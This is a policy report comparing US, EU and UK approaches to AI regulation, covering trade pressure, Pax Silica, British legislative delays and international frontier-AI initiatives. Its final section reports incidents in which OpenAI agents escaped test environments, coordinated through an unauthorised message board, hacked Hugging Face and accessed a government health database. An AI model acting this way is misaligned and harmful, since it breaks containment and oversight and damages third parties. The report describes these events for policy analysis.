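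Twenty organisations had filed answers by the time the OECD analysed them in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. Most described a mix of testing methods, such as red-teaming. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced techniques. Tools for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still uncommon outside a few of these companies.

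These findings rest on companies' own accounts, and the OECD does not check the answers or penalise false ones. Much of the questionnaire calls for free text, so answers may range from a sentence to a page. The 20 companies also volunteered, and firms with poor practices had little reason to do so. The framework's advantage is political, since all three governments support it and an American company can complete the questionnaire without accepting European law.

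Incident reporting is at an earlier stage. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common set of details for incident reports, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. ISO and IEC are drafting a similar standard. A shared form would help a company that must report the same break-in to both EU and California authorities, but the rules would still differ on which break-ins are serious enough to report and how quickly companies must report them.

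### Could one risk report serve all three?

A developer that has written a full safety report on a new frontier model for the EU's Code of Practice might also want to use it to answer the G7 questionnaire and pass an audit based on NIST's framework. There is no official NIST audit, so in this example a business customer has hired an auditor to compare the developer's work with the framework and its supplement on generative AI.

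| Subject | In the EU report? | For the G7 questionnaire | For the NIST-based audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | Yes, in detail | Reusable after removing secrets | Reusable |
| Responsibility for risk | Yes, in the safety framework that goes with it | Reusable | Reusable |
| Bias and false answers | Only if they pose a systemic risk | Needs more | Needs much more |
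| Labels for AI content | Not usually | Missing | Needs more |
| Use in a particular hospital or bank | No | Not needed | Missing if the audit covers that use |
| Work on health, education or climate | No | Missing | Not needed |

The EU's Code, the G7's questions and NIST's framework are most compatible on responsibility for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires a developer to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The developer must describe these roles in its safety framework. It could use the same description to answer many of the G7's questions about governance and to give the auditor much of the evidence for NIST's "govern" function.

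The Code and NIST's framework differ most in the range of risks they cover. The Code concentrates on harms severe enough to affect society at large. NIST's framework also covers unfair treatment, privacy and unreliable answers, which would probably concern a bank buying the model most. If the audit also covers how the bank uses the model, the developer cannot supply all the evidence, because it does not know which customers the bank will assess or how the bank's staff will use the results.

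Secrecy is another problem, because the OECD publishes answers to the questionnaire, while the full EU report goes to the AI Office and may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. The developer would need a public version, which might be too vague to satisfy the auditor.

Following NIST's guidance would not ensure compliance with the Code either. NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so a developer could follow its advice carefully and still not have made the decision on acceptable risk that the Code requires before release.

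The developer could therefore reuse most of its test results and its description of who is in charge, but it would still need three documents. This would save money, because testing a frontier model costs far more than writing about it. The rules are still not fully interoperable, because no regulator has promised to accept a document written for another regulator.

### No mutual recognition for the AI Act

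A testing body outside the EU can certify a high-risk system under the AI Act only if its country has an agreement with the EU that allows this. No known agreement lets American or British bodies do this.

The 1998 EU–US agreement covers only a few kinds of product, such as telecommunications equipment, and predates the AI Act by about 25 years. Its chapter on medical devices never became fully operational, which is a bad sign because medical devices are among the products in which high-risk AI most often needs outside certification.

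British bodies could certify products for the EU until the Brexit transition ended in December 2020. The UK asked for mutual recognition of testing in its trade deal, but the EU refused. Britain still accepts the EU's CE mark on many products, including toys and machinery, so EU manufacturers can often sell there without a second test. A British manufacturer that needs outside certification to sell in the EU must get it from a body the EU recognises.

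The EU's AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products. An American firm selling hiring software, for example, can do the assessment at home, sign a declaration and appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of some biometric systems may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full, so they could need an outside certifier while the harmonised standards are missing.

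Testing companies can also get round the problem by opening a branch in the EU. BSI certifies medical devices for the European market through a Dutch subsidiary, under Dutch supervision. An approved EU body can also subcontract some tests to a laboratory abroad, but it remains responsible for the result.

The AI Act does not require frontier models to have a certificate. The Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, but they need not be European, so an American or British group could test a model for the developer's EU report. The AI Office could use the group's findings but would not have to accept them.

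## Has American trade pressure changed European AI rules?

American trade pressure probably made the EU more willing to delay parts of the AI Act, but it does not seem to have been the main cause. European companies and several EU governments also wanted a delay, and the Act's technical standards were late. The EU kept the rules that burden American developers most.

Most of the American threats concerned EU laws other than the AI Act, especially two on online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to act on illegal content and makes the largest ones assess the harm their services may cause. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest platforms from practices such as favouring their own products over competitors'. Press reports often group both laws with the AI Act as "EU tech rules". This makes it look as though Washington has threatened tariffs over the AI Act more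 often than it has.

### What Washington threatened, and over which laws

| Date | American step | Stated target |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Trump memorandum threatening tariffs | Digital taxes, fines and platform rules |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | The AI Act's Code of Practice |
| 25 August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and platform rules |
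| 24 November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links steel tariffs to digital rules | EU digital rules in general |
| 16 December 2025 | US Trade Representative threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives affecting American firms |
| 23 December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Alleged censorship of Americans online |
| January 2026 | Trump threatens tariffs on eight European countries | Their opposition to American control of Greenland |

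The April letter is the clearest American attempt to change how the AI Act works. The US Mission wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice, though it did not publicly threaten a tariff. The code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late. It still called for reports of serious incidents and outside evaluation of the most powerful models, so the letter had at most a limited effect.

 

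The December threat followed a €120 million fine on Elon Musk's platform X, the first under the DSA. The US Trade Representative named nine companies that could face retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. Mistral was an odd choice because it must follow the same AI Act rules as its American competitors.

The visa bans also concerned online speech. The best-known target was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner from France. He had been in charge of the AI Act when the Commission proposed it, but the State Department objected to his role in the DSA. The other four, two British and two German, ran groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. None was known mainly for work on AI law.

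Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs within days. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his other tariffs did not authorise them. He then turned to other trade laws, which set time limits or require an investigation first, so he can no longer carry out a tariff threat against the EU as quickly. No known American tariff was a response to the AI Act.

### What the joint statement promised

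Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade deal in Scotland on 27 July 2025, under which most EU goods would face a 15% American tariff. In a joint statement on 21 August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without specifying which ones. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge large online services for carrying their traffic. Both sides also agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions.

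The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. The Commission could therefore maintain that its laws had never been up for negotiation, and American officials could keep calling them trade barriers. Trump made his August threat four days later.

The statement's main provision on AI concerns hardware. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, a figure that Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* also cites. It also plans to align its technology security requirements with American ones to keep sensitive technology from reaching "destinations of concern". This brings the EU closer to American export policy but does not change what a developer must do under the AI Act.

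The Council of the EU gave the trade deal its final approval in June 2026, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, a semiconductor trade group.

### Are the rules a barrier to American firms?

The United States argues that EU digital rules work like a tariff on American services. It says the rules' size thresholds single out the largest companies, which are mostly American, and that fines are based on worldwide turnover, including sales outside Europe. It also says European service companies face few comparable rules in the United States. At the end of 2025, six of the seven companies covered by the Digital Markets Act belonged to American groups, and the seventh was China's ByteDance.

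The Commission replies that EU laws apply to every company in the European market, which it says the EU has a sovereign right to regulate. It points to DSA cases against the Chinese-owned platforms TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. The AI Act covers providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union".

Both sides have a point, since a law can treat every company alike and still cost American ones more. The AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models fall mostly on American companies because they build most of the largest models. But the Act is poorly suited to protecting European industry. The French company Mistral faces the same duties once its models are large enough, and many European manufacturers, banks and employers must follow the high-risk rules.

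American companies have a stronger complaint about certification, because the EU does not accept American testing bodies' certificates for high-risk AI. This is a conventional trade barrier that the two sides could negotiate over without rewriting the AI Act. The joint statement provides for mutual recognition of car standards but has no equivalent for AI.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

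European pressure to loosen the AI Act began before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that complex digital rules were holding back European companies. In June 2025 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were not ready. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause the same month.

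In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused the next day, and a spokesman said there would be "no stop the clock". By 18 November, Germany and France were backing a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November.

The Commission therefore changed its position between July and November 2025. The timing fits American pressure, since Trump made his threat in August, but it also fits European explanations. Pressure from the German and French governments grew during those months, and work on the standards ran into further trouble, so CEN and CENELEC had to adopt emergency measures in October to speed up the drafting.

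The best evidence of American influence is a Financial Times report from early November 2025, in which a senior EU official said the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital rules. This shows that the two discussed the changes, but not that the Commission made any of them at American request. Lutnick's steel offer cannot have prompted the proposal, because the offer came five days later.

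The Commission also decided to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, in a work programme dated 11 February 2025, the day Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. Officials must have prepared the programme before he spoke, so the speech itself probably did not prompt the decision, although they already knew that the new administration disliked such rules.

The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing of the delay. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, the obvious concession would have been to delay the duties on general-purpose AI models, which were the subject of the April letter. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, six days after the deal in Scotland, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on schedule a year later. The European companies had also asked for a pause on these duties, but the EU did not grant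 one.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which affect companies across the European economy. American companies that sell hiring or credit software also benefit, so the delay was useful to Washington even if Europeans were its main advocates. But the same law gave the AI Office more power over products built on their maker's own model, including those of the large American developers.

The most convincing reason for some delay is that the standards were late. Without standards, a medical device manufacturer would have had to redesign its product before knowing how regulators expected it to comply. But late standards do not fully explain the result, because the Commission had proposed tying the start date to their availability, and Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates that apply even if standards are still missing. Concern about competitiveness helps explain why governments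 accepted delays of a year or more.

Canada offers a clearer example of successful American pressure. Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later Canada dropped the tax to restart the talks. The EU has made no change to the AI Act that was so directly tied to an American demand.

Trade worries have affected the timing of EU enforcement at least once. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Officials could also hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission's questions to both companies in 2026 show that American pressure has not stopped it from using the AI Act, but a large fine would be much harder to impose under that pressure.

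### Pax Silica

The United States has also sought European cooperation through Pax Silica, an alliance on the supply chains behind AI. It covers areas from mining and chip design to data centres, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It aims to reduce reliance on single suppliers, often China. For example, members might finance a new source of gallium, a metal used in some chips, so that a Chinese export restriction would do less damage.

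The Pax Silica alliance began in December 2025. Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands as a founder, but Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported that the Dutch had not signed. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe. Its membership matters because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for chipmaking machines.

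By then the alliance had 24 members, according to Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists Germany, Greece, Finland, Sweden, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among them. Taiwan supports the principles through a separate statement but is not a formal signatory.

The Commission urged EU governments to join Pax Silica as a bloc, and the pressure to do so grew after some joined alone. Agence Europe reported that some governments feared the United States might try to divide them and wanted a firmer reference to European unity. France was the most sceptical. It called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

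Member states' ambassadors nevertheless approved EU participation without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the declaration. It argued in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", its ability to control the technology it depends on.

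Startmag reports that Helberg promotes "innovation sovereignty" instead of the digital sovereignty favoured in some international forums, which he says risks "synchronized mediocrity". The EU could sign despite this disagreement because the declaration is not legally binding and does not require it to change the AI Act.

### Who signed in San Francisco

In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

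Some EU governments wanted objective criteria because they feared that Washington could use the broad terms in the new text to press allies into new technology restrictions. The text treats software, materials, know-how, components and means of production as possible "sensitive technologies", and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The fullest account of these objections is 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Euronews and the Financial Times.

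They had reason to worry because in January 2025 the Biden administration had issued chip export rules that gave ten EU countries almost unrestricted access to advanced American AI chips and limited access for the other 17. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect. Under the rules, a company building a data centre in Poland would have faced limits that a competitor in Germany would not, despite the EU's single market.

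The dispute over "superintelligence" was partly about law. Researchers usually use the word for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The Commission wanted the text to state that the EU understood "superintelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence", the term the AI Act defines. The final version has a footnote explaining that the two terms mean the same thing for some participants. The footnote settles the terminology but does not narrow the broad definitions.

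Ten countries, none of them in the EU, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

The EU was absent but had not ruled out signing. Member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and it did not obtain authority to sign in time, 观察者网 reports. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign later that week, but whether they did is unconfirmed.

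The declaration refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising closed and exclusive groups in AI. The signatories did not agree a common list of controlled technologies or binding limits on exports to China.

The alliance's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans for a $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

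The signatories proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains, technology security and innovation policy. The innovation policy group matters most for the AI Act. If the EU joins, American officials could use it to argue for lighter AI rules without threatening a tariff, and European officials would have a regular place to answer them.

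## Has the United Kingdom moved towards Washington or Brussels?

Britain has moved towards Washington on AI investment and supply chains, and towards Brussels on trade. It has hardly moved on rules for AI developers, because ministers have not introduced the law they promised in 2024.

### The bill that keeps slipping

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In July 2024 the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, but said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within a year and would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make UK AISI independent of ministers.

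The modest plan would have covered roughly the same companies as the AI Act's systemic-risk duties and left hiring and credit software to existing regulators. It would still have been a step towards Brussels, since Trump had just won an election promising to cancel Biden's AI order. A legal duty to give UK AISI access might also have made it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back at the White House's request in September 2026.

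In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. In June Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session of Parliament, which would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI. That session opened in 2026 and Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, but by early December the government had not introduced an AI bill.

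American influence is probably only part of the explanation. A week before Trump took office, Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, said that Britain did not have to follow the American or the European approach and would test AI before regulating it. The government was also in dispute with the House of Lords over copyright in 2025, and any AI bill would have given peers another chance to raise the issue.

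The Joint Committee on Human Rights tried to restart the process in September 2026. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). He also said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose, so he was not simply asking Britain to copy the EU.

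The government's answer was due on 14 November. Three days later, campaign groups and academics wrote to Burnham to complain that it had not arrived. In the letter, later published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they asked for an AI bill with bans on some uses, an independent regulator and ratification of the Framework Convention.

The answer came on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The committee had found this arrangement inadequate.

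### A global agreement first

Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for a bill.

Burnham hopes to agree the principles through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027 and whose members include the United States, the EU and China. He announced the plan at the United Nations in September, promising to work towards "a common set of global principles and standards" on transparency and access (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026, in Danish). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

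*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the four parts of the plan, now named the Manchester Compact. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

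Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". He has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

The government has said little about what the compact would require. A Liberal Democrat MP asked whether Britain's G20 priorities would include the security of AI models and AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Hansard, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that AI would be "at the heart of our G20 Presidency", but promised full details only after the Miami summit.

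The EU and California already have rules on incident reports and outside evaluation, so much of the compact would be familiar to them. Britain has no such rules for frontier developers and is therefore asking the G20 to accept principles that it has not put into its own law. That makes it easier for a reluctant government to refuse. But British negotiators also have no domestic statute to defend, so they can accept wording that suits others.

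Putting the compact first could also delay the bill. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. If ministers waited until then to introduce a bill, it would be unlikely to become law before 2028, four years after the original promise. Burnham has accepted that governments may need to start introducing safeguards before the summit, but he has not said that Britain would legislate for them.

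EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) notes that the White House opposes global governance of AI. The compact would also have to satisfy China and withstand pressure from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report. It also mentions internal disagreements and a tight timetable. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the British government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. An international agreement gives ministers a reason to wait, but they might not have been ready to legislate anyway.

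Britain is also legislating on the related subject of cybersecurity. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply security rules to data centres and managed IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a deadline similar to one already in EU law. The subject became more urgent after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. He acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the problems AI raises.

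### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain's broadest AI agreement with the United States is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. It also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. On AI, the governments planned joint research, better access to computing power and policies that favour innovation. They also wanted UK AISI and CAISI to work together on measuring what advanced models can do, and to exchange staff. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

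The deal is a memorandum of understanding and is not legally binding. It does not stop Britain from passing an AI law, though a strict one would fit poorly with the promise to favour innovation. The memorandum's operation also depends on progress with a wider trade deal that the two countries outlined in May 2025. Washington could therefore withhold cooperation on AI to get concessions on unrelated goods.

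The United States suspended the technology deal in December 2025. According to press reports, American officials were frustrated that Britain would not make concessions on food and industrial standards, and they also objected to its digital services tax and online safety rules. The tax takes 2% of the British revenue of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces. None of these complaints was about an AI law, as Britain did not have one. The two governments revived part of the deal in 2026.

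Britain gained less security from the deal than the announcement suggested. UK AISI and CAISI were already working together under their 2024 memorandum. The deal called for closer cooperation, but the White House still interrupted British access to American models a year later.

### What Britain agreed with the EU

Burnham has also tried to repair relations with the EU. At a summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026, the two sides called themselves "like-minded, strategically important partners", according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). They plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027. According to Shepherd's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026), it could cover AI safety, quantum computing, digital wallets and secure connections.

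The leaders have not settled how the partnership would work. Their statement also refers to "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", which suggests neither side expects to adopt the other's AI rules. The EU has similar partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and uses them mainly for regular talks and joint projects. Cooperation on testing could combine UK AISI's experience with the AI Office's legal powers, if developers' contracts allowed it.

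Britain has been willing to give up more autonomy on food and carbon emissions. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that, by the summit, the two sides had finished negotiating an agreement on food and plant products, due to start in March 2028, and another linking their emissions trading systems. The food agreement will cut border checks but makes it harder for Britain to accept the looser food standards that Washington wants. Britain has therefore moved towards Brussels on one of the American demands behind the suspension of the technology deal.

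The UK Parliament's *European Partnership Bill* would give ministers the power to put the food and emissions treaties into British law. Some EU rules, including later amendments, could then apply directly in Britain unless ministers decided otherwise. But ministers could use this power only for rules that a treaty covered by the bill requires Britain to apply. The bill names those two treaties and does not mention one on AI.

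The bill would therefore not bring the AI Act into British law. However, clause 11 allows ministers to add further treaties to the list. If Britain and the EU agreed a treaty that required Britain to follow parts of the AI Act, ministers could add it, and regulations could then give those parts legal effect. No such treaty is known to be under negotiation.

Britain would also gain less from an AI treaty than from the food agreement. British firms that sell AI systems in the EU must already follow the AI Act there, so alignment would mainly add duties for firms that sell only in Britain. Manufacturers that need outside certification would benefit only if the EU accepted British certificates, which it refused to do in the Brexit trade talks.

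### The statement with Norway

On 12 November 2026, eight days before the summit, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a statement with Norway. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries will explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, AI chips and military uses of AI. UK AISI and a Norwegian government body, AI Norway, would share testing methods for advanced models and knowledge of the models' risks.

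The British and Norwegian governments also want to promote "more complementary and interoperable international AI governance", which is closer to the EU's language than to Washington's. Because Norway adopts much of the EU's market law, a British test that Norwegian officials found useful could one day help them apply European rules. But the statement creates no legal obligations and changes neither country's laws.

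### A record that points both ways

The table includes some British choices on data protection and online safety, because these laws apply to many AI systems.

| Date | British choice | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Promises rules for the most powerful models | Brussels |
| February 2025 | Refuses to sign the Paris summit statement | Washington, for different stated reasons |
| 2025 | Delays the AI bill | Washington |
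| June 2025 | Loosens limits on fully automated decisions | Away from EU law, but only slightly |
| September 2025 | Signs the Technology Prosperity Deal | Washington |
| January 2026 | Investigates X over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok | Brussels |
| February 2026 | Backs the International AI Safety Report without the United States | Brussels |
| 12 November 2026 | Signs the statement with Norway | Slightly towards Brussels |
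| 15 November 2026 | Signs the San Francisco Declaration; the EU does not | Washington |
| 20 November 2026 | Plans a digital partnership with the EU | Slightly towards Brussels |
| 30 November 2026 | Puts a global agreement before a national law | Neither |

The kind of commitment Britain has made to each side matters more than the number. Its moves towards Washington mostly concern investment, supply chains and the decision not to regulate, while several of its moves towards Brussels involve regulators or laws that can bind companies. None of its agreements with either side on AI itself is legally binding.

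### A bridge between the two?

British ministers like to describe their country as a bridge, and Burnham has pitched it as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The best evidence that Britain can play this role is the Bletchley summit, where it persuaded the United States, the EU and China to endorse the same warning about frontier AI. Britain also coordinates the international network of testing institutes, and its experts still help to write European standards.

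Britain has done little since the Bletchley summit to mediate between Washington and Brussels on the questions that divide them. Like the United States, it refused to sign the Paris statement, and it did not broker a text that Washington and Brussels could both sign. When the European Commission wanted answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it approached the companies directly under EU law. Britain also needs Washington's goodwill to test American models, which limits its influence over Washington as a mediator.

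The Manchester Compact will be a fairer test of this description. If the United States and the EU both accept a British text on incident reports or outside evaluation, the description will be more credible.

### A follower of Washington?

The main evidence that Britain is following Washington is its delayed AI bill, its refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration and the San Francisco Declaration. The strongest evidence is the report that ministers delayed the bill to stay in step with Trump, because it identifies Washington as a reason for a change in British policy. Britain also has a practical motive to follow Washington, since its testing institute depends on American developers and its plans for growth depend partly on American data centres.

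However, Britain has not always followed the United States. In January 2026 its media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. The European Commission began its own investigation into Grok two weeks later. Britain also backed a scientific report on AI risks that the United States would not endorse, and Burnham is now seeking the kind of global agreement that the White House opposes.

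The resemblance between British and American policy is partly a coincidence. Britain had relied on existing regulators since 2023, when Biden used an executive order to make developers report their safety tests. Washington then moved towards the position Britain already held. Both governments are now reluctant to pass an AI law, but Burnham presents international rules as a condition for legislation, while Trump has tried to stop American states from making their own rules.

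### Few AI rules to align

Perhaps Britain has not chosen a side because it has so little AI law to align. This explains how it can sign agreements with Washington, Oslo and Brussels within a short time without changing any duty on a frontier developer, and why the Tech Prosperity Deal and the EU digital partnership can both promise cooperation on AI while requiring almost no change in British AI policy.

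The description fits everyday uses of AI less well. A British employer that uses software to reject applicants must follow equality law and data protection law, much of which comes from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more fully automated decisions, as long as people can challenge the result and ask for human review. The Commission still judged British data protection adequate in December 2025, and renewed until 2031 the decisions that let personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain. Many British companies depend on those flows, which gives Britain a strong reason not to diverge much further from EU law.

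Britain therefore remains closer to Brussels on personal data and online platforms, and has no settled position on frontier models. Its lack of an AI law best explains its record on those models, though American pressure may have helped to keep it from passing one. An AI bill would move Britain towards Brussels if it required outside evaluation before release and let developers reuse their EU safety reports, or towards Washington if it relied on audits that companies arrange for themselves, as they promised in the White House Accord.

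## Can the three agree on rules for the most powerful AI?

The three are unlikely to agree on binding rules for frontier AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029, because his administration objects to global rules in principle. A narrower agreement is more plausible. For example, the three could promise to warn one another when AI agents break out of a test, since each already collects some of the information needed.

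### The break-ins as a motive

The governments at Bletchley Park worried mostly about what AI models might do in the future, but by September 2026 governments could point to actual incidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI had described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that another OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. That month 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

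Some developers were asking for limits too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted companies to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so its chief executive may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. The same rule might also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, as Vice President Vance had warned in Paris.

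The incidents added urgency but led to few new ideas. External testing, incident reports and agreed thresholds had already appeared in the Seoul texts, the G7 code or the EU's Code of Practice.

### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which is less than a page long. The call cites recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards and breaking into real systems, and makes requests of companies, governments and UN members.

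Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get expertise and trusted evaluations. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

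The Call asks companies to include "mandatory" tests in their own protocols, but does not ask any government to require them by law. If tests showed that a new model could shut down a power grid without human help, the proposed institution would convene a meeting, but the Call leaves out the most important detail, which is what governments should be ready to do there.

The Call launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed, as did the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and five other EU countries. Other signatories included the leaders of Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted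 21 countries and reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list remained open, and it is unconfirmed whether Britain joined later.

The Commission gave up little by signing, because the AI Act and the Code of Practice already cover most of the measures proposed for companies in the Call. Britain's decision not to sign is harder to explain, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants the testing, shared standards and incident reports proposed in the Call. But he announced his own plan for a G20 agreement that same week, and he may not have wanted to join someone else's. France, which also did not sign, was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the subject. The British and Norwegian positions are probably close, since the two governments said in their November statement, published by the Cabinet Office, that they would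 look for ways in which "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could strengthen international cooperation.

### The Paris declaration

A meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 produced a longer text. Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All but France had already backed the Call. Four research and campaign groups and ten companies also signed. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, a victim of the July break-in. The United States, Britain and the Commission did not sign, though the declaration remained open to other signatories.

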